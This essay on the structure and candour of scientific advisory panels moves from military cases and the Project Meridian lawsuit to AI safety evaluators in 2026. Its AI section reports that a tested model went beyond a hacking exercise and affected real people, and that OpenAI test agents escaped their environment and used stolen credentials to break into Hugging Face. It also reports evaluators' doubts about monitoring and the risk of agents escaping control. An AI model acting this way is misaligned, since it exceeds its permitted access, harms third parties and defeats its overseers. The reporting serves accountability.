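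Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) sued on 2 November, after the panel had met at least twice behind closed doors. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that the Pentagon broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act by setting up the panel without a charter, open meetings, public records or balanced membership. The groups want a judge to cancel Hegseth's memorandum and stop the panel's work until it complies. They have a stake in the outcome, as POGO had asked for a seat on the panel and received no answer.

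The Pentagon's defence relies on MITRE, the contractor that also manages JASON. According to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), a spokesperson told NPR before the suit that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applied safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Pentagon did not say whether Musk and Luckey were working as temporary government employees or as contractors. If MITRE's staff do write the report, the co-directors may have less influence than their titles suggest. MITRE does not sell weapons, but it depends on government contracts, and to report unwelcome findings it would have to disappoint two men whom the defence secretary had publicly put in charge.

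MITRE's role also matters legally, because the act does not cover groups that the government neither created nor controls, such as JASON. Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, told Obis that the Pentagon was trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", which did not match the memorandum. The memorandum partly supports the Pentagon's position, since it directs Michael to work through a partner organisation. But JASON created itself and chooses its own members, whereas Hegseth commissioned Meridian, set its question and deadline, and announced its leaders. The groups therefore seem to have the stronger argument, unless the Pentagon can show that MITRE chose the other members and controls the work.

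On 16 November the groups asked the court to halt the panel and order the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026). Hegseth wants the findings by 28 January 2027. A ruling after that date could still release the records or stop the Pentagon from relying on the report, but it would come too late to open the meetings or add a dissenting member.

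## Which arrangements went with candour and which with capture

The groups suing over Project Meridian expect rules on charters, members and meetings to produce better advice. The cases since 1941 provide a rough test of this, because governments have taken scientific advice under many arrangements and some of the results are now public.

### Thirteen cases side by side

A panel can show candour only when its finding is unwelcome, so the table marks a case as no real test if the finding suited the sponsor.

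| Case | Who chose the members | Who set the charge | Who paid | Who owned the report | Access to secrets | Second audience | Candid and correct? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butt on night bombing, 1941 | Cherwell | Cherwell | Government | Government | Yes | None | Candid and correct | Better navigation, and attacks on whole towns |
| General Advisory Committee on the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | President | Atomic Energy Commission | Commission | Commission | Yes | None | Candid; right about the early design, which a better one replaced in 1951 | Truman went ahead, and the chairman later lost his clearance |
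| President's Science Advisory Committee on missile defence, 1959–65 | White House | White House | White House | President | Yes | None until members went public in 1968 | Candid and largely correct | Two presidents declined to deploy, and a third went ahead |
| JASON on bombing North Vietnam, 1966 | JASON and the study's organisers | McNamara and the organisers | Pentagon | Pentagon | Yes | None until the 1971 leak | Candid, and correct for 1965–68 | McNamara opposed escalation, but the bombing went on until 1968 |
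| O'Neill panel on Safeguard, 1970 | Pentagon research chief | Pentagon research chief | Pentagon | Pentagon | Yes | Senate, after two members protested | Candid; no attack ever tested it | The research chief misreported it |
| Defense Science Board (DSB) on weapons computers, early 1980s | Pentagon | Pentagon | Pentagon | Pentagon | Few needed | Congress, through its auditors | No real test; 7 of 11 members had financial ties | Tighter rules on conflicts of interest |
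| American Physical Society on beam weapons, 1987 | The society | The society | The society, which sought foundation grants | The society | Yes | Anyone | Candid; its caution held up | Seven months' delay, and beam weapons moved to a later phase |
| JASON on Brilliant Pebbles, 1989 | JASON | Programme office and JASON | Programme office | Programme office | Yes | Congress, through Cheney's summary | No real test, since it was mostly favourable | Cheney quoted the praise and left out the warning about countermeasures |
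| DSB on Gulf War illness, 1994 | Pentagon | Pentagon | Pentagon | Pentagon | Yes | Public | No real test; misleading about exposure | The Pentagon admitted a nerve agent release in 1996 |
| Welch panel on missile defence tests, 1998 | Pentagon, through a research contractor | Three Pentagon offices | Pentagon | Pentagon | Yes | Press, within weeks | Candid and correct | The target date slipped by two years |
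| DSB on tankers, 2004 | Pentagon | Deputy defence secretary | Pentagon | Pentagon | Few needed | Congress | Candid and largely correct | Congress killed the lease |
| JASON on plutonium pits, 2006 | JASON | Congress and the NNSA | NNSA | NNSA | Yes | Congress and the public, in summary | Candid; later experiments support it | The NNSA still wanted new pits |
| National Academies on missile defence, 2012 | The Academies | Congress | Pentagon | The Academies | Yes, with gaps | Congress and the public | Candid; physicists dispute parts of it | The Pentagon adopted little of the plan |

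The government or its contractor chose the members in eight of these cases, and six of the eight panels (75%) delivered a plain and unwelcome finding. Outside bodies chose the members in the other five, and four of those panels (80%) did so. Counting JASON's warnings about Brilliant Pebbles as unwelcome would raise the second figure to 100%, while not crediting JASON's bombing study, because McNamara already had doubts, would lower it to 60%. The totals are therefore useless for ranking the two methods, but they show that officials can appoint a panel and still hear bad news from it. Comparing cases that were alike in most other ways is more informative.

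### Testing each feature

The closest test of self-selecting membership is Brilliant Pebbles, which JASON and the DSB both reviewed in 1989. The DSB, whose members were appointed, gave the more awkward advice, which was to wait. But it had several more months and had heard from JASON first, so the comparison is weak evidence that appointed members are tougher. Self-selection had a clearer effect in 2002, when it kept DARPA's nominees out of JASON and the group lost its main contract as a result.

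Scientists who choose their own colleagues tend to choose people like themselves. In 1972, at the request of the agency later renamed DARPA, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences studied how advisory groups recruited members. *Toward an Open Advisory System* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) reports the committee's account, in which groups usually telephoned established colleagues and asked for names. The committee thought this "buddy system" basically worked, but admitted that it kept turning up "the same old faces".

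The O'Neill panel's chairman, whose institute had missile defence contracts, and its university physicists produced an awkward report together. When the Pentagon misreported it, two of the physicists, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote to the Senate. In this case an outside career seems to have mattered more after the report was written than during the writing. Strong opinions may explain their letters as well as their jobs do, since Goldberger told senators that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from every direction. Professors can also be vulnerable through their research grants. According to *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology, President Johnson is said to have personally crossed out academic projects because the researchers opposed the Vietnam War.

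Having several sponsors helps a group to survive. JASON outlived its Pentagon contract in 2019 because the NNSA stepped in, whereas the President's Science Advisory Committee had only one customer. But relying on a sponsor whose research it reviews can make a group less independent, and sponsors with opposing interests might protect it better. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff 1992) describes the Health Effects Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry founded in 1980 to study vehicle emissions. The two share the cost, and advisory and review panels keep both at a distance from the research. None of the military bodies in the table had an arrangement like this.

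A mandate from Congress seems to help get a finding released. The Department of Agriculture was still withholding JASON's crop-forecasting report three years after sponsoring it, but the NNSA released the summary of the 2026 pit study, which Congress had ordered, within weeks of the protest over the redacted copy. The NNSA was also under pressure from campaigners, who had sued over its factories and care far more about plutonium than about crop forecasts.

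The best test of the right to publish comes from two studies that Congress ordered at about the same time, both of which the Missile Defense Agency held up. The agency owned JASON's 2010 study of how to tell warheads from decoys, and took seven years to release a summary. The Academies owned their 2012 report, which the agency's review delayed by 14 months. Decoys are an especially sensitive subject, which may explain part of the difference. A panel that uses secret information still faces security review even if it owns its report, as the Physical Society learned in 1987. The society avoided this in 2022 by using only public information, but a panel that does so may have to estimate figures that officials know.

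The Academy's own history offers a before-and-after test of outside review. In 1968, before it had a review committee for such reports, one of its panels described the likely damage from sonic booms so loosely that the New York Times called it "very small" in a headline. According to von Hippel and Primack (1972), the panel meant only that a single boom was unlikely to damage a particular building. In *Advice and Dissent* they estimated the yearly cost for a whole fleet:

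1. Some 400 supersonic airliners each fly 10,000 miles a day, and each boom covers a path 50 miles wide.
2. At 60 people per square mile, this exposes people to a boom roughly 5 trillion times a year.
3. After government test flights, damage awards had averaged about $600 for every million such exposures.
4. The damage would therefore come to about $3 billion a year, or about $1 billion on a lower official estimate of the awards.

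An outside reader could have spotted this problem quickly. The Academy then set up its review committee, which, according to Primack and von Hippel, kept some obviously biased reports from appearing in their original form. But review takes time and does not catch everything. The reviewers of the 2012 missile defence report passed a plan whose radars, according to several physicists, could not pick out a warhead.

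Closeness to a decision-maker affects an adviser's influence more than it affects candour. In 1942 Cherwell and Tizard worked on the same question with many of the same figures, and Cherwell's weaker calculation prevailed partly because Churchill listened to him. Even advisers in the White House may not be consulted. The White House Science Council had just finished a study of missile defence technologies when Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, and critics complained in Physics Today that he had consulted neither the council nor his own science adviser. Advisers this close to power usually have to give up addressing the public. Mervis writes in *Mr. President, What About...?* that a president can use their advice only if it stays confidential, but their authority depends on the public's trust in their expertise.

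### Routes to capture

The clearest sign of capture would be a panel that changed its advice when its sponsor's needs changed but the evidence had not. Von Hippel and Primack found such a case outside the military. In 1969 the health secretary, Robert Finch, banned the sweetener cyclamate from food because it had caused cancer in animals, but let manufacturers keep selling it as a drug for diabetes and obesity. An advisory group he convened afterwards agreed that the medical benefits outweighed the possible harm. After a congressional investigation attacked the legality of his decision, the group met again and, with essentially no new evidence, reported that there was no acceptable proof the drug worked. None of the thirteen military cases includes such a reversal, so the evidence of capture in them is less direct.

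A narrow charge can produce an answer that is useful to the sponsor without anyone being dishonest. The Pentagon's research chief told the O'Neill panel to ask only whether the planned deployment, with the planned equipment, would do the job the Pentagon wanted, which left out whether something else would do it for less money. The panel answered the wider question anyway, so members can go beyond their charge if they are willing. The first reviewers of herbicides in Vietnam stayed within theirs, and nobody examined a sprayed forest until other scientists went to Vietnam.

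Officials often leave out scientists who have taken a strong public position, which can also bias a panel. Primack and von Hippel pointed out that critics of a policy usually have to speak out to be heard, whereas its supporters can let officials speak for them. Excluding outspoken people therefore removes mainly critics. But including outspoken people can also make a panel's fairness questionable. When the Academies relied on two committed sceptics to assess parapsychology, the field's researchers had some reason to object.

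Two studies of pesticides in the early 1960s suggest how much the choice of members can matter. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences included people close to the manufacturers and the Department of Agriculture, and nothing could go into a report unless everyone on the subcommittee approved it. The Academy's report on wildlife spent just two pages on the losses pesticides caused, although American farmers were using an estimated 3 billion pounds of pesticide preparations a year. The President's Science Advisory Committee chose a panel of mostly academic scientists that included a conservationist. According to Primack and von Hippel's *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (1974), the panel spent most of a day with Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* had started the controversy, and recommended eliminating persistent toxic pesticides. In this case the president's own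 committee was more independent than the Academy's, but it was not defying Kennedy, who was already worried about pesticides.

Panels that depend on a programme's own data inherit the gaps in that data, as the DSB's task force on Gulf War illness did. A panel can partly make up for this by asking better questions, as JASON did when it used the government's own intelligence to study the bombing of North Vietnam.

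Financial ties are easier to find than to interpret. They hardly matter on minor subjects. *Advice and Dissent* gives the example of an industry-dominated Academy panel that advised the Pentagon on dyeing textiles. On costly weapons, financial ties are a good reason to doubt a favourable report, although they do not show that it is wrong. They are a weaker reason to doubt an unfavourable report, which may go against the advisers' own interests, as when O'Neill's panel criticised a system that brought his institute work.

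Advisers may also censor themselves to keep their access. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Advisor's Dilemma*, argued that advisers tend to misjudge this trade-off because they can see how hard it is to change anything in the current dispute but are still hopeful about future ones. In an invented example, speaking out has a 10% chance of stopping a bad project but would end the adviser's access, while staying quiet preserves the chance to advise on ten later projects. If the adviser expects private advice to have a 5% chance of stopping each one, the chance of at least one success is about 40%, and silence looks sensible. If the true chance is 0.5%, the total falls to about 5%, and the adviser should have spoken. Primack and von Hippel thought that people in politics often have to cut their hopes by about a factor of ten.

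Defenders of silence replied that an adviser who speaks out may be replaced by a yes-man. The worry is reasonable, and after Nixon abolished his science committee in 1973, the White House went without one for a time. But few advisers in the disputes that Primack and von Hippel studied tested how much candour their sponsors would tolerate, since they directly contradicted officials only when those officials had misquoted them by name.

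The last route is to offer a technical substitute for a policy that the advisers already doubt. JASON's scientists meant their electronic barrier to replace the bombing of North Vietnam, but the Pentagon used both. "I was a dupe", one leader of the study told Primack and von Hippel. He resigned from all his government posts because he was convinced that the military would twist any advice he gave. Still, officials can easily ignore a critic who has nothing to propose. Pamuk, in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, considers this kind of tension unavoidable, because advisers must help a government reach its goals to be useful, but doing so weakens the neutrality that gives them authority.

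### The main scholarly accounts

Primack and von Hippel made the strongest case for public dissent. In every controversy they studied, they found that officials had ignored or misrepresented much of the most important advice. They concluded in *Advice and Dissent* that scientists had influenced the outcomes far more by acting publicly than by advising in confidence. The quarrels over Safeguard and the supersonic airliner fit this conclusion well. But they studied issues that had become national debates, and issues settled by private advice seldom reach that stage. Eisenhower and Kennedy, for example, both turned down missile defence after hearing from scientists in private.

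Public campaigns can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the technical finding. In *When Outsiders Can Be Effective* (1974), Primack and von Hippel observed that strategists had argued about nuclear weapons for years while most educated people paid no attention. That changed when the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs. Residents feared an accidental explosion, and their fear brought the scientists' warnings about decoys a wider hearing.

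Bruce Smith and Gregg Herken paid more attention to the officials who receive advice. Smith's *The Advisers* covers advice to agencies and presidents, including the effects of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. He argues that the openness of American government creates the potential for unusual conflicts of interest, which complicates any plan to remedy capture with more openness. *Improving Scientific Advice to Government*, published later in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and warns that rules intended to reduce bias and secrecy may be weakening expert panels.

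*Cardinal Choices* (2000), Herken's book on presidents and nuclear weapons, describes presidents who alternated between accepting scientific advice and resisting or ignoring it. A president's willingness to listen explains the fate of the President's Science Advisory Committee better than its formal structure does, because the structure was much the same under Eisenhower, who listened, and Nixon, who did not. Wolfgang Panofsky, who had led one of the committee's panels, praised Herken for showing how the impact of scientific advice gradually eroded. *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* (2009) likewise found a long-term decline, which may partly be a sign of progress. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, a small elite once had the field almost to itself, and the government now has far more technical staff of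 its own.

Sheila Jasanoff questions whether anyone can separate technical advice from policy. She argues in *Expertise and Regulatory Science* that advisers and officials draw the line between the two while the advice is being given. Her main example is the Environmental Protection Agency, which in 1989 asked its science board to rank environmental dangers. The board's committee admitted that the work was "more policy-oriented than is usually the case", but the agency's critics and supporters still treated the ranking as science, largely because outside scientists had done it. Military advice contains similar judgements. The DSB called corrosion in old tankers "manageable", which depends on how much a government will pay for repairs. JASON could estimate a pit's lifetime only after deciding how much safety margin was enough. Some findings leave much less to negotiate, such as the finding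 that a balloon and a warhead follow the same path in a vacuum.

In *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (2000), Stephen Hilgartner studies how the Academies present their authority and compares their reports to theatre. Committee members argue in private, or "backstage", then present a single view to the public. Confidentiality hides disputes that might make their agreement look weaker. He followed three reports on diet and health. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the Academy cancelled the third before publication. He also doubts that opening meetings would abolish the backstage, because members might move sensitive conversations elsewhere. This is a warning for anyone who expects open meetings to fix Project Meridian, though openness could still help, since rules can change who controls the information.

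Jasanoff and Hilgartner are better at explaining why people believe a panel than whether it was right. Rebecca Slayton comes closer to explaining whether panels were right, because she asks what kinds of expert they lacked. Her *Arguments that Count* (2013) reports that leading science advisers in the 1950s knew missile defence would need fast computers but had no way to analyse the risks of relying on them. They used physics to judge the radars and missiles, which they understood. Computer specialists objected in the late 1960s, but officials could easily dismiss them as pessimists, according to *Who Speaks for Science?*, R&D World's report of a talk by Slayton. Missile defence software cannot be tested in a real nuclear war, so nobody can be sure of finding all its errors. By the 1980s computing had become an established science and its experts had more standing.

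*Disciplining Technopolitics* contrasts physicists, who analysed idealised systems, with computer experts, who dealt with complicated and faulty ones and had to appeal to common sense. Cimbala (2014) notes in a review of Slayton's book that neither group was unanimous about missile defence. Slayton's argument applies directly to self-selecting groups of physicists, who can be entirely candid about radars and still miss a problem that none of them knows how to study. It also partly supports DARPA's complaint that JASON had too few computer scientists, but not DARPA's demand to choose them.

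### Convenient bad news and famous cases

An official may welcome bad news about somebody else's programme. In five of the ten candid cases, somebody powerful outside the programme wanted an independent check on it or already had doubts. Cherwell, who was outside the Air Ministry, commissioned Butt's check on the air force. Eisenhower distrusted the armed services' competing plans, and McNamara doubted the bombing before JASON began studying it. The defence secretary's office asked about the air force's tankers, and a senator required a study of pits that the NNSA had not sought. These panels may have been candid with the programme's owners while telling their own patron roughly what he expected.

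This explanation does not cover every case. The office that ran national missile defence helped commission the Welch panel, which then criticised the programme. JASON gave Brilliant Pebbles a mostly favourable review when some had expected a hostile one. Primack and von Hippel noted that presidents got a more balanced picture when opposing factions in the government had their own advisers, as in the arguments over a nuclear test ban.

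Fame also distorts the comparison, because the arrangements that let advisers speak in public make their reports easier to find. Suppose each of two boards writes 50 reports, 10 of them blunt. Members of the first board may testify to Congress, so five of its blunt reports become well known. The second board works in secret, and only one of its blunt reports leaks. A historian would count five candid reports from the first board and one from the second, although the two were equally candid. This error is especially likely to exaggerate the benefits of publishing and of having a second audience.

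The thirteen cases are less independent of one another than the table suggests. Richard Garwin, Drell and Panofsky each took part in several of the disputes, so the record partly reflects the temperament of a few unusually stubborn physicists. The arrangements also occur in combination. JASON's members choose one another, mostly hold university jobs and work for several agencies, so comparing JASON with the DSB cannot show which of these made a difference.

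A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. The Welch panel alone refutes the idea that a programme office never gets a blunt report on its own work. Dates and letters can also show what caused an outcome within a single case, so the evidence is fairly good that whoever owns a report can delay or withhold it. The evidence that self-selecting membership makes a panel more candid is much weaker, because no record shows what the members would have written under another arrangement.

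## Advisers and evaluators on AI, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON to study artificial intelligence (AI). Physicists had founded JASON, but AI was mainly a field of computer science. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* even defined AI as the work of computer scientists who identified with certain specialities.

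JASON finished the study in January 2017. As FAS (2017) reported, JASON considered AI "of great importance" to the Pentagon's missions. But it distinguished sharply between AI, which performs particular tasks, and artificial general intelligence, which would match people at any task. JASON saw no sign that general AI was advancing like the rest of the field, and advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on it.

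This was a fair description of 2017, when one system might recognise photographs and another play Go, but a poor guide to the next ten years. General ability came from much larger versions of the neural networks that JASON had counted as ordinary AI, not from the small research community it had in mind. By 2026 a single model could write software, break into computer networks and do part of the research on its successor. Because JASON had treated general AI as a separate speciality, it did not see rapid progress in the main field as a warning. Most AI researchers thought much the same at the time, so a panel with more computer scientists might not have done better.

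JASON also doubted that engineers could verify large neural networks the way they verify other military software, and this second main warning has held up well. Such a network has millions or billions of internal settings, acquired in training, so nobody can work out how it will respond to every possible input. The warning was mildly awkward for a department that wanted to put AI into weapons, but no flagship programme depended on AI in 2017.

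### Industry members on the Pentagon's AI panels

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Members of Congress appointed 12 of its 15 commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and other commissioners worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. At first the commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the commission.

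In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the government to raise its spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The following year CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he was chairman, and that venture funds he had backed had made dozens more investments in them. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule. His defenders could also point out that Congress had wanted people from industry because most of the expertise was there.

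The dispute resembles the one over the Defense Science Board's computer panel in the early 1980s. The commissioners may well have been right that the country was spending too little, but their advice suited both the Pentagon and their own employers, so readers cannot judge their candour from it. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies would have been obvious bidders even if there had been no commission, but the award shows how much business their employees' advice could affect.

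Schmidt also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which the Pentagon asked in 2018 to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board took 15 months, held public sessions and recommended that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant that people must be able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. The Pentagon adopted a lightly edited version of the principles in February 2020.

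The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention the principles. It tells officials that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not fully behave as their makers intend. The omission does not revoke the principles, and the Pentagon's lawyers may still apply them. But because a defence secretary had adopted them by memorandum, a later one could ignore them without asking Congress. The board had little time to protest, since Hegseth ordered its merger that same month.

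### How today's AI safety bodies are built

Much of the outside advice on AI safety now concerns models that private companies build. The developer owns the model, the test results and usually the computers, so even government testers need the developer's cooperation.

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK government | Developers, by agreement | UK government, within those agreements |
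| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | US government | Developers, by agreement | Commerce Department, within those agreements |
| International AI Safety Report | UK government (chair), other governments (advisory panel) | UK government | Nobody, since it uses published evidence | Chair and writers |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | UN and donors | Nobody, since developers owe it nothing | The panel |
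| Company safety boards | The company's directors, or existing trustees | The company | The company | The company |
| METR | METR | Donors | Developers, by agreement | METR, subject to the developer's cuts |

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. One of its most candid reports was about a failure in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The report embarrassed the institute at least as much as Anthropic. The institute's staff had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and the testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI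 cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its report on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In one of its best-known early evaluations, it found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may have been correct, but an American trade department had good reason to welcome it. Publishing an unfavourable report on an American company that the administration was promoting would be a harder test of the centre's independence.

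Both international panels depend on public evidence. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report after a summit in 2023, and other governments nominate an advisory panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists contributors from universities, research institutes and the evaluator Apollo Research, and its secretariat is at the UK institute. The writers have the final say over the text. Because they use published work, no developer can cut their findings, but they also cannot see what developers keep private.

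The United Nations panel has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 on the secretary-general's recommendation. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States, the government with the most influence over the leading developers, voted against the appointments. The panel's reports may describe policy choices but may not recommend one, much as JASON declines to advise on policy.

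Company safety boards have more power and less independence. OpenAI's safety committee, made up of company directors, can delay the release of a model. Anthropic designed a trust to elect a majority of the company's directors, and the trust's members choose their own successors, as JASON's do. Outsiders cannot tell how often either body has objected, because the companies own the records.

METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, does more public work inside the companies than any of these boards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. An agent is a model that can act on a computer, for example by running programs. All four companies took part, and working with several rivals gives METR some of the protection that JASON got from having several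 sponsors, since losing one company would not end its work.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes its own assessment of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, noted that the company had also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters. The admissions were fairly candid, but Anthropic was assessing itself and had chosen the evidence.

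Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do great harm, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

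The reason they gave matters more than the rating. A model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, whereas good safeguards might keep working. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference. An official can easily quote advisers' agreement and leave out their warning, as Cheney did in his letter to Congress about Brilliant Pebbles.

METR (2026) had already criticised the company in May, when it reviewed the February report's claim that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the company's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It published both its original review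 and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see how the exchange had changed the text.

The terms of METR's work varied a good deal in the autumn of 2026.

| Publication | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Answers to questions, 212 benchmark scores, one staff interview and 10 working days with the model | Review and edit it before METR signed off |
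| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report | Veto it or cut any part |
| Research speed-up assessment, 5 November | Extensive private data | Cut any non-public information |

For the September test, METR (2026) disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the summary. Jurkovic and colleagues reported in October that the company had made no cuts and that they themselves had changed some wording and a point of method, but none of their conclusions. The outcome was good, but a right of veto can influence authors even if nobody uses it, because they write knowing it exists.

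In November, METR had much better access but could publish less of what it learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods that speed up AI research might increase the risk METR was studying. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

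In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was literally true, and the company thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, but few readers would have guessed that the figure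 was so close to two.

METR was candid by the standard of the military cases. It clearly criticised a company that controlled its access. It is not known whether METR was right about the risk, because even if the risk were a little higher than it believed, there would probably be no catastrophe for some time. Anthropic did not punish METR. On 15 October, five days before the misalignment review came out, the company announced that it was giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. But METR had not told Anthropic to stop anything. A harder test would come if METR concluded that an important model was too dangerous to release while competitors were about to release theirs.

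### The OpenAI dismissals

That summer, OpenAI had given METR the more awkward job of investigating an attack by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. In July, the agents had escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for information that would help with their task. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and estimated that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

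On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

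Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made other employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

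The public evidence does not prove retaliation. METR's detailed report on the break-in, certainly an unwelcome subject, had appeared only six weeks earlier. But OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, and nobody has publicly identified an executive who resented what Korbak told METR. OpenAI's explanation is also plausible, because an employee can share too much with a legitimate investigator, and the company might be unable to prove this without revealing the information again. But OpenAI has not said what kind of information the three allegedly mishandled or who received it, so outsiders cannot check its account. The messages between Korbak and METR, together with the rules that applied to them, would probably settle his case but might reveal little about the other two.

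The dismissals could weaken future investigations even if OpenAI was within its rights. An evaluator needs employees to explain which records exist and where the official account is incomplete. Careful employees will tell the evaluator less if they do not know which conversations could lead to dismissal. These researchers were in one respect more exposed than the physicists Drell and Goldberger, who could return to their universities after contradicting the Pentagon over Safeguard. A company researcher who offends the company may lose a salary as well as access.

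### Which protections the AI bodies have

The protection METR and Anthropic's trust share with JASON is that they choose their own members. This seems to have mattered less in the military cases than its defenders hoped, and an AI developer can get round it by choosing which evaluator to invite. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is dangerous and any one honest evaluator has an 80% chance of noticing. If a regulator assigns one evaluator, the danger goes unnoticed 20% of the time. If the developer can privately consult five, whose errors are independent, and publish only the most favourable report, all five notice only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Without anyone lying, the developer can therefore publish a clean report the other 67% of the time.

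METR's work on Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, which makes it more financially independent than most of the Pentagon's advisers were. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Personal ties are harder to remove. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that many of METR's staff could not meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, who may not audit a partner or a housemate. He praised METR for disclosing the ties, but disclosure does not remove them. Donors can also have ties. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round.

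Access is the evaluators' weakest point. Most JASON members had security clearances, which entitled them to see at least some secret work, although a government could revoke a clearance, as Oppenheimer found. AI evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them. *Agent Risks and Oversight* reports that major findings in the Hugging Face inquiry emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. But an evaluator who receives incomplete records may never learn that anything is missing, which was the problem with the Pentagon's panel on Gulf War illness.

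Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had nonetheless become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Working among a company's employees helps an evaluator understand the company, but it also makes it unpleasant to disappoint them.

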